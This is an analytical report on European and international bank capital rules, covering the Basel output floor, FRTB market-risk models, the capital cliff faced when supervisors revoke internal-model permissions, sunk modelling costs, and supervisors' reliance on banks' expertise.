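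Permanent changes are likely to follow. In May, Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission would start work later in the year on new rules to keep EU banks on equal terms with American ones. By 3 December, the Commission was likely to drop a proposed rebate on the standardised approach from the final reforms, according to *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026). Dealers wanted a new way to recognise that losses in different asset classes may partly offset one another.

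Few banks have asked to use internal models under the new standard. Commission staff regard this as a problem, because they think models suit banks with sophisticated trading businesses and help them manage risk. They also worry that banks will all favour or avoid the same assets if they all use the same fixed weights. So part of the reluctance to restrict market-risk models comes from a belief in their merits. Banks also seem willing to give up permission to use a model when the conditions are demanding enough and the capital saving is small enough.

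The UK has not yet started applying the output floor. Its Prudential Regulation Authority published its final Basel rules in January 2026 and delayed their start by a year, to 1 January 2027. The floor is due to reach its full level by January 2030, at about the same time as in the EU. The Commission's staff document compares progress in other countries:

| Jurisdiction | Output floor in mid-2026 | Timetable |
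|---|---|---|
| Australia | 72.5% | Complete |
| Canada | 67.5% | Further increases frozen |
| Japan | 60% | 72.5% by 31 March 2029 |
| EU | 55% | 72.5% by 1 January 2030 |
| UK | Not started | Starts January 2027, complete by January 2030 |
| United States | None | No equivalent floor in the March 2026 proposal, which would remove credit-risk models |

Australia has shown that a country can apply the full floor to banks that use internal models. But because countries have moved at different speeds, banks elsewhere can argue for further delay by pointing to competitors in countries that have done less.

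### The European Commission reopens the question

EU law required the Commission to assess the banking sector's competitiveness in 2028. Under industry pressure, the Commission brought the work forward and held a consultation in 2026. According to Arnal and Lannoo, the Commission asked whether to extend the transitional exceptions or make them permanent, and whether to apply the floor only to whole groups. It also asked whether 72.5% was the right level, and the options included a higher figure.

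Banking associations focused on the exceptions. The European Banking Federation wanted to prolong them, apply the floor only to whole groups and make it more sensitive to risk. It gave less priority to lowering the 72.5% figure. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents large banks and other firms in wholesale markets, asked the EU to write the exceptions permanently into the standardised approach. The French Banking Federation also called for permanent exceptions in *Restoring Banking Competitiveness to Increase the EU’s Financing Capacity* (2026), arguing that the floor raises requirements even for low-risk lending.

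The associations have a reasonable point about unrated companies. *Competitiveness in the banking sector* (2026), from the German private banks' association Bankenverband, puts the share of European companies without a rating at about 70%, and the standardised approach normally gives them all the same risk weight. The Commission's staff document records the related criticism that the Basel Committee calibrated the standardised weights using only American data. American banks also pass many of their mortgages to government-sponsored enterprises, while European banks tend to keep theirs, so the same floor affects European banks more.

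The associations' figures for the economic benefits are less convincing. The French federation estimates that its proposals would avoid tying up €42 billion of capital in France and allow €496 billion of lending, including €308 billion of mortgages. That is almost €12 of lending for every euro of capital. Banks would lend that much only if they found enough suitable borrowers and did not pay the capital out to shareholders instead. Arnal and Lannoo cite the euro area's central banks, which found no evidence that capital requirements had held back lending. The Commission itself has warned that more mortgage lending could push up house prices where housing is scarce.

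Arnal and Lannoo oppose weakening the floor. They argue that the EU has already softened the Basel agreement, so the question is "not whether to introduce flexibility but whether to entrench it". They expect a series of small changes that would each look reasonable, and fear that together these would erode the floor. They also think the EU would find it harder to demand that other countries follow the Basel standards if it abandoned part of them itself.

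They accept some changes, including temporary relief from the market-risk rules where foreign competitors have a proven advantage. They would reconsider applying the floor to individual subsidiaries as part of a wider integration of the EU banking market. They would also correct a supervisor's additional requirement where it covers the same model risk as the floor.

Some supervisors favour changing the output floor. *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reported on 1 December that a deputy at the French supervisor thought the ECB's review and subsequent model repairs had already dealt with the variability in RWA. The EBA found that PDs had converged, which gives this argument some support, although supervisors still judge some estimates unjustifiably low. Arnal and Lannoo argue that the differences remaining after so much supervision are the reason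 to have an overall floor.

The European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026), a communication of 17 July, promised "clear proposals" on the floor and on the exceptions for unrated companies and mortgages. The Commission has not yet said what it will propose, but it plans to do so in the first quarter of 2027. It is also considering whether to let companies qualify for lower weights without an external rating. That would directly address the coarse treatment of unrated firms, although the result would depend on what replaced the ratings.

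The communication does not propose bringing back IRB for shareholdings or the advanced version for large companies. Regulators have so far kept those restrictions and the 72.5% level for the floor. They dropped most of the complete bans proposed in 2016, and the EU then allowed lower risk weights for some of its banks' most important lending. They have also delayed the full floor and the market-risk rules, in the EU's case by years.

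By the autumn, the main options were making the exceptions permanent, applying the floor only to whole groups, and taking market risk out of the calculation. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) found that permanent exceptions would give the biggest reduction by 2033, while changes to the treatment of market risk would help some banks and harm others. The large banks could not agree on a common request, according to Risk.net's *Europe's banks can't agree on how to fix the output floor*. Some wanted to exclude market risk, and others wanted larger savings from their credit models.

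Governments and supervisors were divided too. Spain, France and Italy asked the EU to reconsider the level at which the floor applies (Agence Europe, *Madrid, Paris and Rome say competitiveness of banking sector depends on rules*). In October the French supervisor was pressing for permanent changes to the floor, which its Finnish and Dutch counterparts resisted (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*). In November the EBA was preparing advice on the capital rules and hoped to deliver it before the end of the year (Wilkes, 2026, *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive*).

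Any change to the floor may take a long time. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner responsible, wrote in an article for International Banker's *Europe’s Banking Future* (2026) that the EU had to make its banking reforms as one coherent package, which also covers contentious subjects such as deposit insurance. Wilkes (2026), in *EU’s plan to get competitive faces big legislative hurdles*, had already questioned whether such a large package could produce results quickly. In this case delay works against the banks, because the rules are already set to tighten by law. The floor is due to rise to 60% on 1 January 2027, before the Commission plans to publish its proposals, and the exceptions for unrated companies and mortgages will end after 2032 unless the EU extends them.

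## The capital cliff

Rule-makers gave banks years to prepare for the output floor. A bank whose supervisor revokes its model permission may have to switch to the standardised approach much faster, and its required capital could jump as soon as it does. That jump is the capital cliff. It might explain why supervisors who find serious faults in a model still hesitate to withdraw it:

1. A bank's models give it a lower capital requirement than the standardised approach would.
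2. If the supervisor revokes permission, the standardised approach applies at once.
3. The bank must then raise capital or cut its lending.
4. Shareholders, borrowers and politicians blame the supervisor for the consequences.
5. The supervisor expects this and chooses a milder measure.

The cliff would not exist if the supervisor had refused permission at the start, because the bank would have taken on only as much business as its capital could support under the standardised approach. If this argument holds, the cliff helps entrench the permission.

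### How far a bank would fall

The bank in the Basel Committee's example has RWA of €76 billion with its models and €140 billion without them. Under an 8% requirement, and leaving the output floor aside, it needs €6.08 billion of capital with its models and €11.2 billion if it loses all of them, an increase of 84%.

Suppose the bank has €10 billion of capital. Its capital ratio falls from 13.2% to 7.1%, which is below the minimum. The bank must find another €1.2 billion of capital or reduce its risk-weighted assets by €15 billion, about 11%.

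The bank has the same loans and capital as it had the day before the revocation. If the standardised figure is more accurate than the model's, the bank was already this weak and the revocation only revealed it. If the model was more accurate, the bank is as strong as it looked and the new requirement is excessive. The bank has to comply either way, and lenders who see a ratio below the minimum may not wait to find out which figure is more accurate.

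The more capital a bank's models save, the more its requirement rises if it loses them. A bank with modelled RWA of €126 billion and the same standardised figure would need only 11% more capital after losing its models, while a bank with modelled RWA of €56 billion would need 150% more. The threat of withdrawal is therefore weakest against the banks whose models save the most. Some of those banks have safe loans. Others have understated their risk, and the more they understate it, the harder their permission is to revoke.

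For some portfolios, the capital cliff is very small. When the ECB reviewed banks' models between 2016 and 2021, some banks responded by asking to give up certain models and return to a simpler approach. They had presumably concluded that the capital saving did not justify the work of fixing the models. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) mentions these requests but does not give their number.

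### Why the banks with most to lose may report the lowest risk

A bank with plenty of spare capital could survive a large increase in its requirement. But there is evidence that banks with little spare capital report lower risk than their competitors do.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares different banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD) for the same borrower at the same time. This was possible because several banks fund each syndicated loan, and US regulators collected each large bank's PDs for these loans. The data cover 15 banks and 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. One bank's PDs were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it.

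Banks with lower Tier 1 ratios, which count only better-quality capital, tended to report lower probabilities of default (PDs). A ratio one percentage point lower was associated with PDs 0.07 percentage points lower, against a median PD of 0.70%. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in PDs between banks with little capital and those with ample capital reached about one percentage point. On a typical loan, such a gap could change risk-weighted assets by a third.

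The same bank's estimates also tended to be lower, relative to other banks', when its own capital ratio was lower, which suggests that these banks were not simply more optimistic about risk. The relationship was stronger for large loans and for privately held borrowers, about which there is less public information to contradict a bank's estimate. The PDs of banks with little capital also explained less of the interest rates they charged, so those banks seem to have priced loans using information they left out of their PDs. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), the published version, reached the same conclusions.

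Plosser and Santos compared banks with one another rather than with actual defaults, so they could not show that the lower estimates were wrong. Some banks were also still in a trial period, so their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements. Behn and colleagues' German evidence is stronger on both points, and they too found lower PDs at banks with less capital to spare.

Trading losses allow a faster check. A bank's losses should exceed its daily value-at-risk on about one trading day in a hundred, or 0.63 times a quarter. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted these exceptions at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, using 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to what the models implied, but the average was 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52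 in 2007–2009.

Banks that started a quarter with equity one standard deviation lower had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, after adjusting for lasting differences between banks and for shocks common to all of them. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk, so risk-taking alone should not produce more exceptions. The relationship was stronger when the financial system was under stress. A supervisor is therefore most likely to discover that a bank has understated its risk at a time when revoking its permission would be most dangerous.

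A bank badly prepared for the financial crisis could have lost equity and had a failing model at the same time without intending to mislead. Begley and colleagues used the penalties for inaccurate models to address this objection. The usual multiplier of three applies to a bank with up to four exceptions in a year. From the fifth exception, the bank faces closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier, which reaches four at ten exceptions. Once a bank has crossed the threshold, it already bears much of the burden of the extra scrutiny, so it has less reason to avoid further exceptions.

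Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that a model's quality is unlikely to change abruptly at the fifth exception, whereas the bank's incentive does change there. A bank with five exceptions may still be somewhat more likely to have a poor model than a bank with four, but it is hard to explain a fivefold difference that way. The result also matters for the design of milder sanctions, because a scale of penalties can have a small cliff, and a bank that has gone over it may behave worse than before.

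### How the output floor shrinks the cliff

With the full output floor, the Basel Committee's bank has RWA of €101.5 billion instead of €76 billion and needs €8.12 billion of capital. If it loses all its models it still needs €11.2 billion, but the increase is 38% instead of 84%. The floor reduces the cliff only for banks whose models save a lot of capital:

| Modelled RWA (standardised RWA of €140 billion) | Rise in required capital on losing all models, no floor | Rise with the full 72.5% floor |
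|---|---|---|
| €126 billion | 11% | 11% |
| €101.5 billion | 38% | 38% |
| €76 billion | 84% | 38% |
| €56 billion | 150% | 38% |

With a floor of 72.5%, a bank's RWA is already at least that share of the standardised figure, so its requirement can rise by no more than 38% (1 ÷ 0.725 = 1.38). The EU's current floor of 55% allows a rise of up to 82%, which will fall to 67% when the floor rises to 60% next year. With a floor of 100%, which US law in effect already imposes on banks with model permission, the requirement would not rise.

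With €10 billion of capital, the bank would start from a ratio of 9.9% under the floor instead of 13.2%, but losing its models would still reduce the ratio to 7.1%. The floor helps if it leads the bank to hold more capital beforehand. To keep its ratio at 13.2% under the floor, the bank needs about €13.4 billion of capital, and losing its models would then leave it with a ratio of 9.5%.

A supervisor may be able to revoke a single model without raising the total capital requirement of a bank already constrained by the floor. The Basel Committee's bank has modelled RWA €25.5 billion below its floor. Suppose the supervisor revokes permission for a portfolio with RWA of €20 billion under the model and €40 billion under the standardised approach. The bank's total RWA before applying the floor rises to €96 billion, still below the €101.5 billion floor, so its capital requirement doesn't change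 and the cliff would be a poor reason to leave a bad model in place.

The EU's temporary exceptions undo part of this. A bank can use the lower weight for unrated companies when it calculates its floor, but not if it loses its models. Losing them could therefore more than double the capital requirement of a bank that lent only to such companies. Extending the exceptions in their present form would preserve that part of the cliff. If the EU wrote the lower weights into the standardised approach itself, as some banking associations have requested, the cliff would shrink again, but only because that approach would have become more lenient for every bank.

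Risk.net's *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* estimates an average RWA rise of 8%, which roughly indicates how much extra capital the floor will make EU banks hold in advance. According to EBA monitoring cited by Arnal and Lannoo, EU banks as a whole would need only a little more Tier 1 capital to meet the full Basel III rules, although some banks that rely on models are affected more. Banks can evidently absorb a substantial tightening if they have most of a decade to do it, but these figures are little guide to how a bank would cope if it had to adjust within months.

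### Whether the fall has to be sudden

A supervisor can avoid much of the cliff by withdrawing a model gradually. For example, it could require a bank's RWA for a portfolio to be at least 70% of the standardised figure in the first year, 85% in the second and 100% in the third, and then revoke permission to use the model. The bank could build up capital from its profits over those three years.

Gradual withdrawal has drawbacks. The bank keeps using a model its supervisor has rejected, and it may hold too little capital until the last step. Investors might judge the bank by its eventual capital requirement as soon as they learn of the plan. A long timetable also gives the bank and its allies time to seek a reversal, as banking associations have done with the output floor.

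Withdrawing models one portfolio at a time can also split the fall in a bank's capital ratio into smaller steps. If the Basel Committee's bank lost its model for a tenth of its credit RWA, and the risk weights on those loans doubled, its total RWA would rise from €76 billion to €82.2 billion. Its required capital would rise by 8%, and its capital ratio would fall from 13.2% to 12.2%. EU permissions already apply to separate rating systems, so this needs no change in the law. The ECB encourages banks to move small portfolios to the standardised approach themselves. Gradual withdrawal works less well if a bank has a bad model for its largest portfolio or the same fault in all its models.

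A bank with enough spare capital can manage even a complete withdrawal of its self-assessment rights. With €12 billion of capital instead of €10 billion, the capital ratio of the Basel Committee's bank would fall from 15.8% to 8.6%, still above the 8% minimum. In practice, banks must also meet capital buffers and bank-specific requirements, so part of the apparent surplus is not spare.

For market-risk models, the amounts were modest even during the financial crisis. Begley and colleagues estimated that the capital charge based on value-at-risk averaged $1.67 billion at the banks they studied in 2008, or 4.1% of Tier 1 capital. If losing the model had doubled the charge, as it does in the Basel Committee's example, an average bank could have covered the increase by withholding about half of that year's dividends. For the most exposed bank, the increase would have been 161% of dividends.

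A bank can also increase its reported capital without raising equity or cutting lending. In 2011 the EBA told large European banks to increase their capital ratios. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues, in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, found that banks substantially increased their reported capital by reducing regulatory adjustments, the corrections used to calculate regulatory capital from book equity. Their book equity did not rise to match, and their risk did not fall. A bank that lost the right to use its own models might do the same, which would soften the cliff but also reduce the public benefit of revoking that right.

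The extent of this varied a lot between countries, which Mosk and colleagues take as a sign that some national authorities tolerated it at their own banks. This fits the idea that supervisors are reluctant to force a bank to raise capital, but it is indirect evidence that they fear blame. The argument that they do rests mostly on how visible each mistake would be. If a supervisor revokes a permission and the bank stops lending, borrowers know whom to complain about. If it leaves a bad model in place and the bank fails years later, it can share the blame with the bank's managers, its auditors and the economy. But supervisors usually keep model decisions confidential, and they could wait to act until the bank is profitable and investors are willing to buy new shares.

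### What supervisors do instead of revoking

EU law gives supervisors many options short of revoking permission. They can accept a repair plan under Article 146 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), and can also impose higher multipliers, capital add-ons or other measures under *Article 101 Ongoing review of the permission to use internal approaches*.

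The ECB relies mainly on obligations and limitations. An obligation requires a bank to fix a problem by a deadline. A limitation restricts how the bank may use the model or changes the model's results, usually until the bank has fixed the problem. The ECB may revoke the bank's permission if it ignores either one.

| Measure | Required capital | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation to repair the model | Unchanged until the bank repairs it | Continues |
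| Higher multiplier or capital add-on | Rises by an amount the supervisor sets | Continues |
| Minimum value for an input, such as loss given default (LGD) | Rises if the bank's own estimates are lower | Continues |
| RWA floor at the standardised level | Rises at least to the standardised figure | Continues |
| Revocation for some loans | Rises to the standardised figure for those loans | Ends for those loans |
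| Full revocation | Rises to the standardised figure for all loans | Ends |

The law on inaccurate market-risk models now puts less emphasis on revocation. Under the late-2020 wording reproduced in *Title VII Prudential Supervision*, a supervisor that saw too many exceptions had to revoke the permission or make the bank improve the model promptly. Since July 2024, the choice has been to "review the conditions for the permission" or require prompt improvement. The new wording also applies to a single trading desk rather than the bank's whole model, so a withdrawal would cause less disruption.

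The ECB used these measures when its 2016–2021 review found widespread serious faults. Among its investigations of models for retail and small-business lending, 95% of those that examined LGD found at least one high-severity fault in how the bank estimated it. For PD, the figure was 67%. The review led to 253 supervisory decisions, some still in preparation when the ECB published its report, and 74% contained at least one limitation. Banks had 12 to 18 months to meet more than 40% of the obligations, less than 12 months for a quarter, and longer for the rest.

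The limitations and the model changes the ECB approved lowered the banks' ratios of highest-quality capital by an average of 0.71 percentage points. The Basel Committee's bank would lose about six points if it lost all its models. The ECB was therefore willing to raise banks' requirements, but by far less than revoking all their models would have. If it had revoked permission wherever it found a severe fault, dozens of large banks might have needed capital at the same time. A supervisor that revokes one bank's models can expect other banks to take over that bank's lending, but not if they have all lost their models too.

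This does not show that fear of the cliff decided the outcome. The ECB generally tried to fit the measure to the fault, adjusting a faulty input where it could and applying an add-on or floor to the bank's RWA where the faults affected several inputs. The ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models* explains that these measures compensate for underestimated risk while banks make repairs. If the measures compensate fully, the public loses little by letting the bank keep its model.

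However, a supervisor can compensate precisely only if it knows how wrong the model is. For lending to large companies and banks, which seldom default, the ECB often could not tell how far off the LGDs were. In several cases it required banks to use values at least as high as those fixed by the foundation version of IRB. Such floors give a supervisor a usable threat even when full revocation is implausible, because they can remove most of a bank's capital saving on one portfolio at a time.

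In a few cases the ECB doubted both the PDs and the LGDs, and set a floor for the bank's RWA at the standardised level. For the loans concerned, the bank then needed at least as much capital as if it had lost its permission. The ECB still considered the floor less severe than revocation, because the bank could choose whether to repair its model or return to a simpler approach. The capital cliff cannot explain that preference, since the floor had already imposed the capital increase. Under the floor, the bank kept the chance to repair a model in which it had already invested and to recover the capital saving later.

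## Sunk investment in models, data and staff

Managers who have spent years and millions on a faulty model may repair it rather than abandon it because they feel they have gone too far to stop, although the money is gone either way. Past spending matters to a rational bank only if it changes what the bank can gain or lose from now on. It may make another method expensive to adopt, or leave the bank with a model that needs only maintenance to keep reducing the capital the bank must hold.

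### What a bank has to build

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at the cost of internal models while investigating whether capital rules held back new banks. The CMA's *Barriers to entry and expansion* (2015) describes what a bank needed before it could win approval for the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach:

- at least two to five years of detailed data on its lending, and often a new data warehouse to hold them
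- rating systems that estimate the probability of default and other inputs, which the bank must keep developing, validating and maintaining
- experienced risk staff, and sometimes a new management structure
- proof that it had used the rating systems in its own business for at least three years
- time and expertise for the application itself

The three-year rule makes it harder for a bank to build a model just for its supervisor while its loan officers rely on something else. It also makes the bank pay for the model for years before it saves any capital. Principality Building Society, a mutual lender, began work on its IRB models in 2006, applied in July 2012 and won approval in August 2013.

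The CMA removed the banks' own cost figures from the published version of its paper, but American regulators published some. For the OCC's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for Risk-Based Capital Standards* (2007), 19 institutions estimated that they would spend an average of $42 million each over several years to adopt the advanced version of Basel II, mainly on software and system development. Ten of them said they would have spent 45% of the money anyway to improve their risk management, so the OCC attributed roughly half, about $21 million per institution, to the rule. Seven estimated the recurring expense, which averaged $2.4 million a year.

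These were forecasts, and they left out senior managers' time. Upkeep has probably turned out higher in Europe, where the ECB's review of internal models produced thousands of findings for banks to fix.

### Which costs can entrench the permission

The CMA describes a cost as sunk if a firm cannot recover it when it leaves the market. Money a bank has sunk into a model should not affect its decision to keep the model. If its supervisor revokes permission, the bank does not lose everything it bought, because it can still use the model to price loans and manage risk. Keane points out in *Capital, Compliance & Competitive Edge*, a presentation on regulatory change, that many banks also base their accounting estimates of future loan losses on these models.

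Sunk spending can still be a good political argument. The 2007 American rule required banks with at least $250 billion of assets, or $10 billion of foreign exposures, to use the most advanced methods. A bank that built models because the law required them could fairly complain if the authorities then told it to abandon them, and legislators might sympathise.

Switching costs are a better reason to keep using models. A bank that loses its models has to sort every loan into the regulator's categories, calculate the standardised risk weights and change its reporting. A bank refused permission at the start would have to do the same work, but without dismantling an existing system. The output floor has removed much of this expense, because a bank with models must now calculate the standardised figure as well. Switzerland's version of the final Basel III rules requires a quarterly table comparing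 the modelled and standardised figures, according to UBS (2025).

The yearly saving from the models matters most. At the OCC's average costs, a bank that wants a 10% return would build models only if they saved at least $4.5 million a year, enough to cover $2.4 million in upkeep and a $2.1 million return on the $21 million it would have to spend. Once it has built them, it will keep them as long as they save more than $2.4 million a year. It would therefore keep models that save $3 million a year, even though it would not build them today.

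The same arithmetic shows roughly how much harder a bank should fight a withdrawal than it would have fought a refusal. The permission is worth the annual saving, net of upkeep, divided by 10%. If the bank has not yet built the models, it must also subtract the cost of building them.

| Bank | Annual saving | Annual upkeep | Loss if refused before building | Loss if withdrawn after building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
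| Small saving | $5 million | $2.4 million | $5 million | $26 million |
| Large saving | $50 million | $2.4 million | $455 million | $476 million |
| Large saving, models ten times as expensive | $50 million | $24 million | $50 million | $260 million |

By the OCC's figures, sunk investment adds less than 5% to what a bank with a large saving stands to lose. It multiplies the loss fivefold for a bank with a small saving, but that bank has only $26 million at stake. Sunk investment could explain most of a large bank's resistance only if models cost far more than the banks forecast.

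The expense of building a model also makes it harder for new banks to compete away the saving. Supervisors do not limit the number of permissions, but a new bank lacks the data and the three years of use needed for permission, and it has fewer loans over which to spread the fixed costs. Metro Bank, a newer lender, told the CMA that it needed six to ten times as much capital as the largest banks for a comparable mortgage. Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) figures show a gap that large only for mortgages below about 60% of the property's value, though the gap was still almost threefold at 70% to 80%. Established banks therefore have a reason to defend the permission even after they have recovered what they spent on it.

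### Why a bank needs permission to stop

European law made banks invest more in models than they might have chosen to, and then made the models harder to abandon. Article 148 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, *Conditions for implementing the IRB Approach across different classes of exposure* (2022, UK-retained version), required a bank that adopted IRB to use it for all its exposures. The bank could do so in stages, but it needed its supervisor's agreement to leave some loans on the standardised approach.

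Under Article 149, in the same law's chapter on the *Internal Ratings Based Approach*, a bank needs its supervisor's prior permission to return to the standardised approach. It must also show that it is not proposing the change to reduce its capital requirement, that the nature and complexity of its exposures make the change necessary, and that its solvency and risk management would not materially suffer. The same conditions apply to a bank that wants to replace its own estimates of loss given default with the supervisor's values.

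The condition about capital shows what the legislators feared. Internal models do not give lower risk weights for every kind of loan. The PRA's figures in the CMA paper put the average modelled weight at 12.7% for ordinary British mortgages of 70% to 80% of the property's value, against 35% under the standardised approach. For UK credit cards, the modelled weight was 107% and the standardised weight 75%. A bank that could choose a method for each portfolio would take the lower weight every time:

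| Method for £100 of mortgages and £100 of credit-card lending | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| IRB for both | £119.70 | £9.58 |
| Standardised for both | £110.00 | £8.80 |
| IRB for mortgages, standardised for cards | £87.70 | £7.02 |

If the bank could choose between approaches, it would need 20% less capital for the same loans than under the standardised approach alone. A one-way rule is a sensible answer to that problem.

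Article 149 also applies to banks with better reasons to stop using their own models. If a bank's model gives a higher capital requirement than the standardised approach, its supervisor may suspect that the bank wants to switch to save capital. If the model gives a much lower requirement, switching could reduce the bank's capital ratio enough to raise doubts about its solvency. Meanwhile, the supervisor has to keep inspecting a model that neither side may value much. Article 149 does not limit the supervisor's power to revoke a permission, but it requires a bank that wants to drop a weak model to prove a formal case, when a simple agreement could have been enough.

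By 2024 the EU's legislators had concluded that they had encouraged too much modelling. In the preamble to that year's amendments, they acknowledged that before the financial crisis some banks had used IRB for portfolios with too little data. A bank that uses IRB for one class of exposures no longer has to use it for all of them. Until 10 July 2027, a bank can also return to a simpler method by giving at least six months' notice, unless the supervisor objects within three months. Supervisors may still block regulatory arbitrage, but a lower capital requirement does not by itself prove it. The EU suspended Article 149 altogether for shareholdings, where it was ending IRB anyway.

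### Giving up models for small portfolios

Banks had begun to drop models before the easier exit procedure could make much difference, since it opened only in July 2024 and required six months' notice. The ECB reported in August 2025 that the number of rating systems at banks under its supervision fell by 18% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, and by about 30% for smaller portfolios. Banks also scaled back their plans to extend IRB to further loans by about a quarter.

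The one-way rule evidently did not stop a bank from leaving when its supervisor also wanted it to. The ECB had been urging banks to simplify, and its guide of February 2024 explained how they could return to the standardised approach (ECB FAQ). The easier exit then attracted more interest. By August 2025, another 25% of IRB banks were discussing it with their supervisors, in addition to those that had already applied.

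In March 2026 the ECB repeated its advice that banks give up models that cover small portfolios, rely on limited representative data, take a lot of effort to run or are expensive to maintain. Sunk investment should make banks most reluctant to give up these models, because they save little compared with what they cost to build. Yet banks gave up many of them. Keane attributes this to upkeep costs that had come to exceed any capital benefit for some asset classes, and to banks' difficulty in getting changes approved.

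This gives supervisors a way to remove weak models without revoking anything. If they enforce the standards strictly, models become more expensive to maintain, and banks that save little capital by using them will ask to stop. The method is limited because banks keep the models for their most important portfolios, where even expensive repairs cost less than the capital the models save. The number of rating systems fell by 18%, but the share of exposures that banks modelled fell by only 3.3%.

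### Giving up models for market risk

Market-risk models are a harder test because large trading banks had relied on them for decades. The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB) made these models more expensive to run and less rewarding. A bank now needs approval for each trading desk, must show that the model explains the desk's daily profits and losses, and faces an extra capital charge for risks with too few observable prices.

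The output floor reduces the reward further, because a bank whose credit models have already lowered its capital requirement to the floor gains nothing from modelling market risk as well. Risk.net's *FRTB internal models in fight for survival* reported that the floor was forcing large lenders to consider abandoning their own models. *Floored*, in the trade publication Central Banking, described a milder loss of appeal for credit models.

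UBS moved to the standardised approach for market risk when the new Swiss rules took effect in January 2025. Risk.net's *UBS takes standardised approach for FRTB* reports that it was one of the largest banks to drop its models, and quotes sources who thought it could return to them later. Bank of Montreal (BMO) also chose the standardised approach under the Canadian version of the rules, which applied to it from the first quarter of 2024 (BMO 2024).

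UBS's decision seems to have added little to its market-risk RWA, which was $23.8 billion at the end of 2025, against $22.5 billion in mid-2024, when the bank still used a mixture of models and standard formulas. Risk.net's *UBS’s market RWAs fall below pre-FRTB levels* reports these figures and notes that the bank was running down old assets, so they do not isolate the effect of the change. They do fit the idea that a bank will write off a long investment in modelling if the alternative needs little extra capital.

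A bank that has given up its models would have to pay again for data, systems and approval before it could return to them, so it needs a larger and more dependable saving to return than it needed to stay. The EU's temporary relief from the market-risk rules runs only until the end of 2029. If a model cost $21 million to build and $2.4 million a year to run, and the bank could count on only three years of savings, it would need to save about $10.8 million a year to earn a 10% return, compared with $4.5 million a year if the permission were permanent.

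The relief has done little to encourage modelling in Europe, according to *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026). Market-risk specialists told Wilkes (2026) that several small differences in the US rules together give banks a stronger incentive to use models (*PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves*). BMO and UBS think their own regulators might yet follow the softer American rules, according to *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026). Even so, risk managers expect American-style reform to increase modelling only slightly, and only on certain desks, according to *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026).

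Large US banks must always meet at least the standardised capital requirement, so their credit-risk models cannot save them any capital. *The Value Add of Advanced Approach U.S. Capital Requirements* (2018), by the consultancy FedFin, argued that at large banks with simple businesses the models took up managers' and supervisors' time without making the banks any safer. Those banks had paid for data, systems and staff, as European banks had, but withdrawing their permission to use the models would relieve them of the upkeep without taking away any capital saving.

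## Supervisors' dependence on the expertise of the banks they supervise

When banks invested in internal models, they also hired many of the people who understand them. A supervisor that wants to withdraw approval for a model has to explain what is wrong with it, but the bank that built the model usually knows it best. Supervisors may therefore leave a bad model in place because they cannot prove it is bad.

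### Four kinds of dependence

A supervisor can depend on a bank for data, for knowledge of its models, for ideas about how to measure risk, and for labour.

To check a probability of default (PD), a supervisor needs to know how the bank rated its borrowers and which of them later defaulted. The bank holds those records, and if they are incomplete, the supervisor will struggle to show that the PD is too low. Supervisors can reduce this dependence by collecting data themselves. For example, the Bundesbank's own register of loans allowed Behn and colleagues to show that German banks had underestimated defaults.

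Even with good data, a supervisor may not understand a bank's model. The staff who built it know why they left out a variable or discarded a year of losses, and inspectors have to learn this from them. If the supervisor proposes to revoke the bank's permission to use the model, the same staff can dispute every criticism. An official who cannot follow their arguments may be too embarrassed to say so and accept them instead. A large bank with many modellers can produce such arguments more easily than a small one.

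Dependence on a bank's ideas is harder to notice. Supervisors who have learned to think about credit risk in terms of probabilities of default and losses given default tend to respond to a bad estimate by asking for a better one. They may never consider whether anyone can estimate the figure reliably, and so may not consider withdrawing the bank's right to estimate it.

A supervisor may also have the data and the skill but too few people to redo the bank's work. Having fewer models to supervise would reduce the workload, which is one reason for the ECB to encourage banks to give up models for small portfolios. But revoking a permission against a bank's wishes requires an investigation, a formal decision and perhaps a court case, while leaving the model in place requires no immediate work.

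Supervisors' dependence on a bank's expertise helps to entrench a permission because the burden of proof shifts once the supervisor has granted it. A bank applying for permission has to satisfy the supervisor that its model meets the conditions, so missing data and poor explanations count against it. To revoke the permission, the supervisor has to make the case, and the same gaps work in the bank's favour. The ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025) notes that ECB decisions must set out the facts and legal reasons behind them.

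Once a supervisor withdraws approval for a bank's model, it needs much less of the bank's expertise, because the standardised approach leaves fewer judgements to check. Dependence on that expertise can therefore delay the decision, but it does not make the standardised approach unworkable.

### How the ECB reviewed banks' models

The best evidence that supervisors can judge models for themselves is the ECB's Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM), which it carried out with national supervisors between 2016 and 2021. Before sending in inspectors, the ECB wrote a guide explaining its interpretation of the law. It also prepared standard data requests and common tests so that inspectors would not have to rely on each bank's account of good practice.

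The ECB reviewed nearly all the market-risk and counterparty-risk models of the banks it supervised. It could not inspect every credit-risk model, so it chose those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst. Those investigations covered 66% of the relevant exposures. To judge performance, the ECB used the banks' own validation and audit work, supervisors' opinions, and comparisons between banks.

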